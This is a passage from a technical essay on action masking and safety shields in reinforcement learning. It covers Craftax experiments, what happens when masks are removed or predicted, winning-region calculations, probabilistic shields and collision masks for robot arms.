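Lowering the bonus too soon can also hurt exploration. Matthews and colleagues tried weights of 0 and 0.01 when tuning PPO for Craftax and chose 0.01, though with only one run per setting. Reducing the weight gradually avoids some of this risk, and O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a similar practice as common in Q-learning. SCALAR lists a gradual reduction only for the learning rate. If a method reduces both, it has to lower the bonus first, because a policy can no longer respond to the change once the learning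 rate is near zero. A method that trains separate skills could sensibly start lowering the bonus for each skill once that skill succeeds reliably.

**Penalizing the useless action** by subtracting 0.08 from its reward widens the gap from 0.02 to 0.1. The programmer needs the same list of useless actions as for a mask, but mistakes in the list do less damage. If a listed action turns out to be worth 1, an agent can still take it and lose only 0.08, whereas a mask would make it impossible. The penalty has to be chosen with care, since agents gathered nothing under the largest penalty in Huang and Ontañón's experiments.

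Penalising every action equally avoids the need for a list of useless actions, but it has no effect in the one-step case, because all the rewards fall by the same amount. In a longer task, it favours finishing sooner. However, dying also ends the episode, so an agent that rarely reaches the goal could learn to die early to avoid further penalties.

Taking the most probable action needs no change to training. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) notes that many papers train a stochastic policy with an entropy bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. When the agent can observe the whole state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

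Removing a policy's randomness is riskier in Craftax-Classic because the agent sees only the 7 × 9 squares around it. If an agent without memory walks into a wall, it sees almost the same thing on the next step and may walk into the wall again. A random action would eventually free it. SCALAR's agent without memory already moved back and forth in narrow dungeon corridors, and removing its randomness could make that worse. It would still take little compute to run the trained policies with and without randomness and compare how often they succeed and how many torches they place.

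Only the mask removes an action regardless of its value, which helps if the list is right but is a serious drawback if an action that looks useless is needed.

### What a mask leaves in place

A mask still lets the agent use permitted actions pointlessly. For example, an agent trying to collect a diamond can waste wood by placing a second table next to the first. The entropy bonus, now calculated over the allowed actions, still encourages some of this. A state-dependent mask could exclude placing a table when one is already nearby, but someone would have to think of that rule and similar ones for other actions.

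A mask also doesn't prevent the side effects of useful actions. When SCALAR trains a skill in isolation, the reward depends on whether the agent has obtained what the skill is supposed to provide. It doesn't directly penalise using too many materials or finishing in a bad position. The actions involved may all be necessary, so a mask can't rule out a wasteful run without ruling out a careful one. SCALAR discourages such waste by counting the rewards from later skills.

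A badly chosen reward can also encourage the same kind of distraction through other actions. Of the 22 achievements in Craftax-Classic, 12 aren't part of the recipe for a diamond. An ordinary agent with the mask derived from that recipe, but still rewarded for all 22 achievements, could no longer earn seven of the 12: the three swords, placing a stone, placing a plant, eating the plant and waking up. The other five, which include collecting a sapling and defeating a zombie, all use "do", which the mask allows, so the agent would still be rewarded for them. Changing the reward would remove the incentive for all 12.

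Matthews and colleagues had this kind of reward problem when designing the full game. When every achievement was worth 1, agents learned to stay out of the dungeons, because monsters usually killed them soon after they went down. The designers then made harder achievements worth up to 8. Masking actions that the task never requires would not have helped, because an agent can avoid a dungeon by walking elsewhere.

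## Running a policy when its mask is missing or must be predicted

For safety, SCALAR proposes masking never-required actions during training so that the policy doesn't learn to take them. However, the policy also doesn't learn to avoid them. If someone later runs it without the mask, those actions become available again, with scores that training never corrected.

### The score of an action the agent never takes

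Suppose a skill has four actions, all with starting scores of 0, and a static mask excludes the fourth. After training, the three allowed actions have scores of 4, 0 and 0. The excluded action's score received no gradient, so it is still 0. With the mask on, the agent takes its favourite action about 96% of the time and never takes the fourth. Without the mask, the fourth action has probability

$$\frac{e^0}{e^4 + e^0 + e^0 + e^0} = \frac{1}{57.6} \approx 1.7\%$$

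If an agent running without its mask has a 0.0174 chance at each step of taking an action that was masked in training, the chance that it takes the action at least once in 100 steps is $1 - (1 - 0.0174)^{100}$, or about 83%. Masking an action only in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid it afterwards.

The risk of choosing an excluded action grows with the number of excluded actions. The mask for collecting wood in Craftax-Classic allows five of 17 actions. If one allowed action has a score of 4 and all the other actions have 0, the policy chooses one of the 12 excluded actions on 17% of steps once the mask is gone.

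These scores may understate how likely the excluded action is without the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that, in a simple model of the policy, each update changes the scores in a state by amounts that add up to zero. Under a mask, the same holds among the allowed actions. Three allowed scores that start at 0 would therefore end at about 2.67, −1.33 and −1.33, which gives the same masked policy as 4, 0 and 0. The excluded action, still at 0, would then have a probability of 6.3%, nearly four times that of either action the agent tried and rejected.

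In a neural network, the excluded action's score can also drift during training. The mask stops updates to the weights that belong only to that action, but the score also depends on hidden layers that all the actions share, and those keep changing. Nothing in training corrects the drift. Always taking the most probable action would avoid the excluded one in the example, but it could choose an excluded action in a state where the allowed actions have lower scores.

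A state-dependent mask creates a different problem, because the agent learns about the action in states where the mask allows it and may then favor it in states where the mask does not. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this in the full Craftax, where the agent can descend only at a staircase. Early in training, a network trained with masks gave descending a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible. The network had learned to favor descending, but it had no need to learn where descending was possible because the mask blocked the action everywhere else.

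### Two experiments with the mask removed

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in their resource-gathering task and then tested them without it. The agents often tried to command an empty square or the other player's unit, which wasted the step.

| Map size | Return with mask | Return without mask | Wasted choices per episode without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.53 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.93 | 137 |
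| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.32 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.37 | 151 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps, so on the largest map the agents still chose a usable unit about a quarter of the time, far more often than by chance. They had evidently learned a good deal about where their units were, although the mask made this unnecessary. They also did far better than the agents trained with penalties, except on the smallest map, where those trained with the mildest penalty did better.

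Zabounidis and colleagues report a much larger drop. The best of their agents trained only with masks scored 45.6 in the full Craftax with the mask on and −0.9 when tested without exact masks. Scores for the other two kinds of network also fell to −0.9, and scores in Craftax-Classic fell from about 19 or 20 to between −0.8 and −0.9.

These scores come from a test with predicted masks, but the agents had no trained predictor. The main text attributes the scores to removing the mask, while an appendix attributes the collapse to the missing predictor. The paper doesn't specify what the agents received instead. They may have run with no mask, or with an arbitrary one from an untrained predictor.

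The score suggests a problem beyond a missing mask. In Craftax, each point of health counts for 0.1 and the player starts with nine, so an agent that dies without a single achievement gets a return of −0.9. Even an agent that wasted most of its steps should occasionally collect some wood or a sapling. A mask that wrongly excluded essential actions would more easily explain such a total failure. The −0.9 is therefore poor evidence of how much an agent loses when its mask is simply switched off.

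There are also reasons to expect a larger drop in performance in Craftax than in μRTS. Huang and Ontañón's mask was incomplete, so their agents still issued some invalid orders in training. Their task was short and simple, and an invalid order only wasted a step. In Craftax, the agent has to survive for much longer, and the mask blocks harmful actions such as walking into lava, which ends the episode.

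In the small MiniHack task Corridor-5, the return of agents trained only with masks fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the environment by default subtracts 0.01 for each invalid action that takes no game time. An agent that reached the stairs after 70 such actions would score only 0.3.

Both experiments removed masks that blocked invalid actions, most of which have no effect. Removing a mask that blocks actions the task never requires could harm the agent more, for example by letting it spend its wood on a sword.

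### Training a policy to do without its mask

If the mask won't be available later, the agent can practise without it before training ends. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *CAMEL*, do this with simulated robots. A language model writes a simple control program, and the mask allows only actions close to the program's suggestion. At step $t$ of a training run of $T$ steps, the mask applies with probability

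$$\epsilon_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{0.2\,T},\; 0\right)$$

The mask is always applied at the start of training and never after the first fifth. The policy also receives the current limits on its actions as an input.

In tests without masks, the four-legged robot did about as well as one trained with masks from an expert policy. The one-legged robot did better than with ordinary training but worse than with the expert's masks. The two-legged robot gained nothing, probably because the language model's program mostly made it stand still or tilt over.

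Similar findings come from work on shields, which use a safety rule and a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents became over-reliant on a shield that was suddenly switched off, but could learn to imitate one that was phased out gradually. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, most of them with safety filters, and tested them with and without the filters. Some became dependent on the filter and others didn't, even when only the random seed differed, so one agent's success without a filter is weak evidence that another agent trained the same way will succeed.

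Punishing an agent for attempting blocked actions doesn't necessarily prepare it to run without the mask. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a snake game in which some agents lost 100 points whenever the shield blocked them. When they played without the shield, they avoided collisions less well than agents that had trained without one. The paper suggests that the penalty came too early, for moves that might lead to a crash, whereas unshielded agents learned from the crash itself.

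*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, by Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, compares a masked agent with one that learned from penalties. The agents assigned computing tasks from cars to roadside servers, and an assignment was invalid if, for example, the server lacked capacity. The masked agent learned faster and earned a final reward of about 280, compared with 240 to 250 for the penalty-trained agent. The penalty-trained agent chose invalid actions up to 65% of the time at first and about 3% of the time at the end.

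Sayegh and colleagues then estimated how much each input influenced the agents' choices. Inputs that determine whether an assignment is valid, such as free capacity, accounted for 52% of the total influence in the masked agent and 60% in the other agent. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that a masked agent relies partly on its mask to exclude invalid assignments.

All these methods let the agent try the excluded actions at some point. This is acceptable when the mask is only meant to speed up learning, but it defeats the purpose of SCALAR's safety proposal, because an agent that has learned from experience to avoid an action may still take it occasionally.

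That compromise is rarely necessary with a static mask, because the mask is a fixed list that the program can keep applying after training with almost no extra computation. A state-dependent mask is harder to keep because it requires facts about the current state. A simulator can supply those facts exactly, but a robot may have to infer them from a camera image.

### Predicting which actions are valid

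Zabounidis and colleagues' solution, feasibility classification, trains the network to predict the mask. They add a small output for each action that estimates the probability that the action is valid. During training, the exact mask supplies the right answers, and the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss, the second measures the prediction errors, and $\lambda$ was 10 in the main experiments. Once the exact mask is no longer available, the program allows every action whose estimated probability of being valid exceeds 0.5.

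In the full game, only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid in a typical state, so a predictor that marked every action invalid would be right more than 80% of the time. Focal loss, one version of the loss, therefore gives less weight to predictions that are already good. If the network assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, the weight is $(1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.01$, and at 0.5 it is 0.25.

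Focal loss still treats all actions alike, although some mistakes matter much more than others. The second version also weights each action by how much a mistake would change the policy:

$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl|\log \pi_{\text{exact}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\bigr|$$

Here $\pi_{\text{exact}}$ and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ are the policies under the exact and predicted masks. If the predictor wrongly excludes an action that the policy would take half the time, the error gets roughly 500 times the weight it would get for an action with probability 0.001. The calculation uses a penalty of −20 for excluded actions, because minus infinity would make some weights infinite.

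The weighting made a large difference in the full Craftax:

| Network | Never masked | Focal loss, predicted mask | Weighted loss, predicted mask | Weighted loss, exact mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 26.9 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 27.5 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 43.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 48.8 |

The hybrid agent lost about 11% of its return when predicted masks replaced exact ones. The paper reports a 2% loss because it compares the agent's return with predicted masks, 43.2, to the 43.9 of the agent that never had a mask. So an agent that must run on predicted masks performs about as well as one trained without masks, though masking can still speed up early training.

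Learning to predict the mask also helped the hybrid agent when the exact mask was available, raising its return from 45.6 to 48.8. The other two networks did slightly worse when they learned to predict the mask.

The predictor reached an accuracy of about 99%. If that figure counts each action separately and the errors are independent, a mask for 43 actions contains at least one mistake on about 35% of time steps. Most of these mistakes are probably harmless, but a predictor can be highly accurate and still make a serious one. For example, if the agent is on a staircase in one time step out of 1,000, a predictor that never allows descending is right about that action 99.9% of the time, but the agent can never leave the first floor.

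The weighted loss helps with such mistakes only if the policy is likely to take the action. It gives little weight to actions the policy rarely chooses, which makes sense for earning reward but is less suitable for a safety guarantee, where taking such an action even once may matter.

### Learning the facts behind the rules

A predictor can also learn the facts that the rules depend on, leaving a logical calculation to apply the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) applies this approach to puzzles. In one version of Sudoku, the agent sees a picture of handwritten digits and has to learn which digits it shows. The programmer supplies the precondition of each action, such as that a 1 can be written in a square only if its row and column contain no other 1.

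Nobody labels the digits. After each move, the agent finds out only whether the move broke a rule, and it learns as follows:

1. A neural network reads the picture and assigns probabilities to possible sets of facts, such as "the top left square contains a 1".
2. A logical circuit gives zero probability to impossible sets, such as those with two digits in one square.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of all the sets in which the chosen action's precondition holds.
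4. Training moves this total towards 1 if the move was legal and towards 0 if it wasn't.

When choosing an action, the program takes the single most likely set of facts and excludes every action whose precondition fails in it. This treats the most likely set as certain. If three sets of facts have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an action is legal only in the first, the mask allows the action even though it has a 0.6 probability of being illegal.

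Han and colleagues tested the method on 16 tasks, and it earned or tied for the highest final reward on all of them. The table shows the share of training episodes that contained at least one violation, for the hardest or largest version of three puzzles. PLPG is an earlier method that learns soft masks, which make actions less likely without excluding them.

| Task | PPO: reward, violations | PLPG: reward, violations | Learned facts: reward, violations |
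|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | −5.2, 100% | −3.3, 18.3% | 2.7, 4.3% |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | −0.6, 100% | −1.6, 98.2% | 1.0, 1.5% |
| Sudoku from pictures, 5 × 5 | −2.2, 100% | −1.4, 53.7% | 0.8, 2.5% |

Across all 16 tasks, the new method's violation rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%, while PPO's was above 98% on 14 of them. Violations were more common early in training, before the network had learned to recognise the facts. When Han and colleagues replaced the logical circuit with an ordinary neural network, learning became highly unstable.

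The method depends on correct rules, and Han and colleagues leave unknown or incorrect rules to future work. It also needs the environment to report violations. Making an unnecessary sword breaks no rule of Craftax, so the method would have no signal from the game to learn that the task doesn't need one. The method could still supply facts for a task-derived mask, such as whether a table is nearby, as long as those facts affect which actions are legal.

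### An error rate in place of a certainty

With an exact mask, the probability of an excluded action is zero at every step. With a predicted mask, it depends on how often the predictor wrongly allows the action and how often the policy then takes it. If these probabilities are $\varepsilon$ and $q$, and each step is independent, the chance of at least one use in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon q)^T$$

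Suppose the predictor wrongly allows descending on 1% of steps, and the policy then chooses to descend with probability 0.3, as the network trained only with masks sometimes did. The chance of at least one forbidden descent in 100 steps is about 26%. If the policy had learned to avoid descending, and chose it with probability 0.001, the chance would be about 0.1%. A predicted mask is therefore safer with a policy that has also learned to avoid forbidden actions, which a policy doesn't learn from training with an exact mask.

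Testing can put a limit on a mask predictor's error rate but can't show that it is zero. If a predictor makes no mistakes in 10,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or 300 mistakes per million steps, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only while conditions resemble those of the test, since predictors can make more errors in unfamiliar conditions.

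## What a mask can guarantee

A predicted mask has an error rate. An exact static mask gives a certainty instead, though a narrow one. Let $E$ be the set of actions that the mask excludes while a skill is running. For every state $s$ and every action $a$ in $E$,

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = 0$$

The agent therefore has no chance of taking an excluded action during the skill, however long the skill lasts. The equation doesn't involve the environment's response to actions, so it holds in any surroundings, even if the camera image is broken or the network is untrained. To this extent, *SCALAR* is correct to suggest that a mask could give guarantees under distributional shift.

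The guarantee has four conditions:

- The program applies the mask every time the agent acts, and sets the probability of excluded actions to exactly zero.
- The program is running the skill that the mask belongs to.
- Each command still has the effect it had when someone wrote the mask.
- Nothing else can send commands to the actuators, which are the motors, valves or game controls that carry out actions.

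Running the right skill matters because each skill has its own mask. When an agent works through a chain of skills, an action is excluded throughout only if every mask in the chain excludes it. In the diamond task, the mask for collecting wood excludes 12 actions, but only seven stay excluded for the whole task. If a bug ends a skill too early, the next skill's mask also takes effect too early.

A mask excludes a command, which is usually a number in a list. If an update to the game reorders the list, the same mask will block a different action. An action can also continue after the mask changes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) provides test environments with "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat for several steps. If the last action of one skill repeats after the next skill has begun, the environment can carry out an action that the next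 skill's mask excludes.

Robots often take commands from sources other than the policy, such as a human operator or an emergency controller. A mask on the policy doesn't restrict those commands.

### The same harm by another route

People who ask for a safety guarantee usually care about outcomes, and permitted actions may still lead to the outcome a mask is meant to prevent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a hot-water tank for which a static mask may achieve little. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. The agent can open or close the valve, and must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

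A static mask that excludes closing the valve leaves it open, so the tank can overflow. If the mask excludes opening instead, the tank can run dry. Both masks guarantee that the agent never takes the excluded action, but neither keeps the tank safe. A mask that excludes nothing doesn't either, so no static mask can solve the problem.

A static mask rules out an outcome only if every route to it includes an excluded action. To check this, a programmer can delete the excluded actions from a model of the environment and search for any remaining route. In Craftax-Classic, masking the sword-crafting actions prevents the agent from owning a sword, because crafting is the only way to get one. A static mask can't prevent the agent from dying while still letting it collect a diamond, because the agent has to walk to reach the diamond and could walk into lava. Static masks therefore work best for outcomes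 that are almost identical to the excluded action.

Even when the test succeeds, the guarantee about the outcome depends on the model being accurate. If a new version of the game let players find swords in chests, the agent could get a sword even though the mask still stopped it from making one.

### States from which the agent can stay safe

To prevent an outcome without giving up useful actions, a designer generally needs a state-dependent mask. The mask must keep the agent out of unsafe states and out of any state where it could no longer be sure of avoiding them. Computing such a mask requires looking more than one step ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

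Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, and let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ contain every state that action $a$ could lead to from state $s$, however unlikely. The calculation starts with all the states outside $U$ and removes more in rounds:

$$W_0 = S \setminus U, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{s \in W_i : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a\}$$

Each round removes the states in which every action could lead outside the current set. If there are finitely many states, this eventually produces a fixed point, a set $W$ that another round would not change. $W$ is the greatest fixed point, rather than a useless one such as the empty set, because the calculation starts with every candidate and removes a state only when it has to.

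The mask then allows action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when $\mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. The proof that the agent stays safe is by induction. The agent starts in $W$. In every state in $W$, the mask allows at least one action, because the calculation removed any state without one, and every allowed action keeps the agent in $W$. The agent therefore never leaves $W$, which contains no unsafe states. This holds for any policy restricted by the mask, whether or not the agent has been trained.

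Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do the same calculation starting from the unsafe states. They repeatedly add "dangerous" states, from which the environment could force the agent into an unsafe state whatever the agent did. This takes time proportional to the size of the model. Control engineers use the same idea for machines whose states vary continuously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls a region a control invariant set if suitable inputs can keep the system inside it indefinitely.

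This proof needs conditions that the guarantee about actions did not:

- The agent starts in $W$.
- The model includes every result that an action can really have.
- The program can tell which state the agent is in, at least to within a known margin of error.

The mask also has to be active from the first step. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) describes a safety check for drones that is reliable only if the drone's current state is safe, so the check has to run from launch. If it is switched on in mid-flight, the drone may already be in a state with no safe action. The safety proof then doesn't apply, and the designer needs a fallback, such as braking or landing.

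### A corridor with a cliff

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of cells numbered 0 to 5, with a cliff at cell 5. A step left moves it one cell, or leaves it in place if it is already at cell 0. A step right moves it one cell, but it may slide one cell further.

| Cell | Left leads to | Right may lead to | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 or 2 | left, right |
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | left, right |
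| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 | left, right |
| 3 | 2 | 4 or 5 | left |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | left |

The calculation starts with cells 0 to 4. A step left from any of them stays within the set, so the first round removes nothing and $W = \{0, 1, 2, 3, 4\}$. The mask must exclude "right" at cell 4, which is next to the cliff, and at cell 3, where a step right could make the agent slide over the edge. The mask is the same whether the agent slides half the time or once in a million steps, because $\mathrm{Post}$ ignores probabilities.

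The agent can still slide from cell 2 to cell 4, and it can then leave by stepping left. If its goal were at cell 4, it could get there only by sliding from cell 2. A static mask would have to exclude "right" everywhere, so an agent that started at cell 0 would never move.

The calculation takes more rounds when the danger lies further ahead. Suppose cell 4 is so steep that even a step left may send the agent over the cliff. The first round then removes cell 4, leaving $W = \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$. The mask must now also exclude "right" at cell 2. No single step from there reaches the cliff, but the agent might slide into cell 4, where no action is safe.

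A mask derived from the task can interfere with one designed for safety. Go back to the original corridor, and suppose the goal is to get as far as cell 3. Moving left never helps with that, so a task-derived mask excludes it. If the safety mask then excludes "right" at cells 3 and 4, an agent in either cell has no actions left. Repeating the calculation with "right" as the only action gives

$$\{0,1,2,3,4\} \to \{0,1,2\} \to \{0\} \to \emptyset$$

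No cell is safe, not even the one furthest from the cliff, because an agent that can only move right will eventually fall. If the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches cell 3 or 4, however, every cell is acceptable, because the final state has to be safe but doesn't need a safe action, as Krasowski and colleagues note. Anyone who wants both kinds of mask should therefore compute the safety mask from the actions that the task mask leaves, and account for what happens when the skill ends. In SCALAR, another skill may take over at that point, and its mask would have to allow "left".

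### Rules that cover several steps

Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. The rule that the tank's valve must keep its setting for three seconds is one of them, because the water level alone doesn't show how long the valve has been open. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". They compute a shield from the rules as follows:

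1. Translate the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of the relevant history, such as how long ago the valve last moved.
2. Write a second automaton that describes roughly how the environment can behave. For the tank, this includes the ranges for inflow and outflow.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses its actions. For the tank, the game has 602 states.
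4. Find the states from which the agent can always keep to the rules. Game theorists call this set the winning region, and it plays the role of $W$.

The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in. From 93 litres, the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. Similarly, the agent can close the valve only when the level is at least 4 litres, since up to 3 litres can flow out before it may open the valve again.

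Alshiekh and colleagues use the same kind of induction as above to prove that their shields are correct. They also prove minimal interference, which means that a shield blocks an action only if allowing it would create a real chance of breaking the rules in some environment consistent with the model.

The model can be crude, and can even include behaviour that never occurs, as long as it includes all the behaviour that does. The tank's model doesn't describe how much energy the heater uses, even though the agent is trying to minimise it. But if the valve could let in 3 litres per second, the proof would no longer apply, because it only covers environments that match the model.

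In tests, computing each shield took less than seven seconds. In one test, a simulated car with eight distance sensors drove around a block. The car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that shields handle safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, so no finite stretch of behaviour can prove a violation. A drone that never takes off is safe from colliding with a building, but it also never reaches its destination. A shield can help with liveness by keeping the drone from draining its battery on the way, but the agent must still choose the actions that get it there.

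### Masks that depend on the past

A designer who has no model can write a condition for each action directly. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, do this with a version of temporal logic that refers only to the present and the past. Each action has one formula, and the mask allows the action when its formula is true. For the tank, the conditions are:

- The agent may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and, if the valve is now closed, it was also closed at the two previous steps.
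- The agent may close the valve if the level is at least 4 litres and, if the valve is now open, it was also open at the two previous steps.

To update a formula, the program needs only the current facts and the truth values of the formula's parts one step earlier, so its memory use doesn't grow as the episode goes on. Building a shield from a temporal rule can take much more computation, because in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule.

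The first of two theorems is that masking leaves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with fewer actions in some states, if the agent can see the truth values of the formulas' parts along with its usual observations. The best policy for that problem is also the best among all policies that obey the mask. The second theorem is that, for any shield, some set of past formulas blocks exactly the same actions, provided the formulas can refer to the states of the shield's model.

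Both theorems leave much to the designer, who has to supply the figures 93 and 4, which a shield would calculate from the model. If the designer writes 95 by mistake, the agent will never open the valve above 95 litres, and the tank may overflow. Without a model, then, the method guarantees which actions the agent takes and when, but not the outcome. Varricchione and colleagues also assume that at least one action is available after every possible history, which the designer has to ensure.

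One experiment shows the benefit of giving the mask information that the policy lacks. A robot serves drinks and snacks to four guests at a party. It can't recognise children or remember whom it has served, but the mask uses this information to block the "serve" action when the robot would give alcohol to a child or serve someone a second drink or snack. An earlier method that only rewarded the robot for obeying the rules had a median of 164.5 violations. The masked robot couldn't break the rules and learned to complete its deliveries sooner.

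In the other experiment, a boat has to sail clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points for arriving at a checkpoint from the right direction and loses 1 point per step, so it can score well by moving back and forth across one checkpoint. An ordinary Q-learning agent did this and made no net progress. The mask allowed each direction of movement only after certain checkpoints. For example, the boat could sail west only if it had last passed the southern or eastern one. The masked agent learned to complete laps. A static mask couldn't have worked, because the boat needs all four directions to get around the track.

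### Masking, replacing and projecting

Instead of masking, a program can enforce the same set of safe actions after the agent chooses, either by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one or by projecting it, which means changing it to the nearest safe action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats masks and projections as two forms of shield, with masks used for lists of actions and projections for continuous actions. The safety proof applies to all three methods because it depends only on the action the environment receives.

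Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and found that replacement was the most common method. They also compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. All three prevented every violation, while ordinary agents still committed some even after training had levelled off.

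| Method | Result for the drone | When Krasowski and colleagues recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | lower average reward than replacement | lists of actions, where it is easy to implement |
| Replacement | highest average reward of the three | continuous actions |
| Projection | lower average reward than replacement | when a suitable safety formula already exists |

Masking may have done worse partly because, for continuous actions, this experiment required the safe region to be a box with the same centre as the full action space, which could exclude many safe actions. The later masks by Stolz and colleagues don't have this restriction. Projection tends to put the agent right at the edge of the safe region, where small numerical errors can leave the program unable to find any safe action.

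The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Masking a list of actions requires checking every action at every step, while replacement requires checking only the action the agent chose, if a safe substitute is ready. The difference is small with 17 actions but can matter when each check involves simulating a machine.

In these tests, both replacement and projection worked better when the agent lost some reward each time the program changed its action. The agent then learned to propose safe actions more often, which masking gives it no incentive to do.

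### Allowing some risk

Absolute safety is sometimes impossible. If a gust of wind could always blow a drone into a building, every state is dangerous and no shield can guarantee safety. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a probabilistic shield. It allows an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The limit on steps is necessary because even a very unlikely accident becomes almost certain if the agent continues for long enough.

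This rule limits the risk of each decision but not the total. In an example from the same article, an agent makes four choices between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the threshold is 10%. At the first step, the shield allows the risky action, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. If nothing goes wrong, the same reasoning applies at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that takes the risk every time meets with disaster with probability

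$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

A shield could keep track of the risks already taken, but it would be harder to compute and would restrict the agent's actions because of dangers it had already escaped. The threshold doesn't necessarily limit the total risk.

Accepting a little risk can still be worthwhile. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone flew the long way around a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, at a safer distance than the unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a zero threshold, though it had more accidents than with a zero threshold.

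Pranger and Könighofer's software makes such shields much easier to use. The user supplies a model of the environment, a description of the unsafe states and a threshold. The program computes the risk of every action in every state before training, then gives the learning algorithm an ordinary mask at each step. One of its test environments resembles the corridor, with lava and tiles on which the agent has a 10% chance of slipping. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, agents rarely fell into the lava. Agents without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

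If no action meets the threshold, the software allows the least risky ones. This is a sensible default for an agent that must act, but the guarantee then no longer holds. A user who relies on it should record each time this happens.

The main obstacle now is the model, which the software generates automatically only for its own grid worlds. In other environments, the user has to provide it. The model also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small problems. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even when the true probabilities are unknown, a shield can be built from recorded data so that, with a stated probability, it contains only safe actions.

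### A mask for robot arms

Listing every state is impossible for a robot arm with seven joints. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, compute a mask for the arm's immediate surroundings as it moves:

1. Take a small box of joint positions that the arm could reach in one step.
2. Pick 1,024 positions at random and use a simulator to check which of them would cause a collision.
3. If too many would, cut off the parts of the box where they lie and test again, up to 12 times.
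4. Compare the remaining region with the box in the direction of the policy's chosen movement. If the region doesn't reach as far as the box, shorten the movement in the same proportion, even if it would have stayed inside the region anyway.

If the region still fails the test after the last round, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the region's centre.

The formal guarantee is that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of the region's volume would cause a collision. For a sequence of eight movements, the chance that at least one region fails this standard is at most eight times 0.5%, or 4%. The paper's formula seems to require about 2,100 samples per test for this level of confidence (assuming a natural logarithm, as is usual), so the guarantee may not fully cover the settings in the experiments.

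To turn a statement about volume into one about collisions, we must also assume that the arm is equally likely to move to any point in the region. A trained policy doesn't choose points evenly, and it might repeatedly move the arm to the small part that causes collisions. Beaudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the arm makes only one movement in each region, and they add samples around the intended movement. They also assume that the simulator detects collisions correctly and that objects stay still between updates.

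The method was tested on a simulated arm that had to pick up a can among other objects. RAIL, an earlier method, uses a simplified model to predict the arm's possible movements.

| | Successful attempts | Time steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

RAIL also comes with a formal guarantee against collisions, so its 0.8% suggests that some of its assumptions failed in this test.

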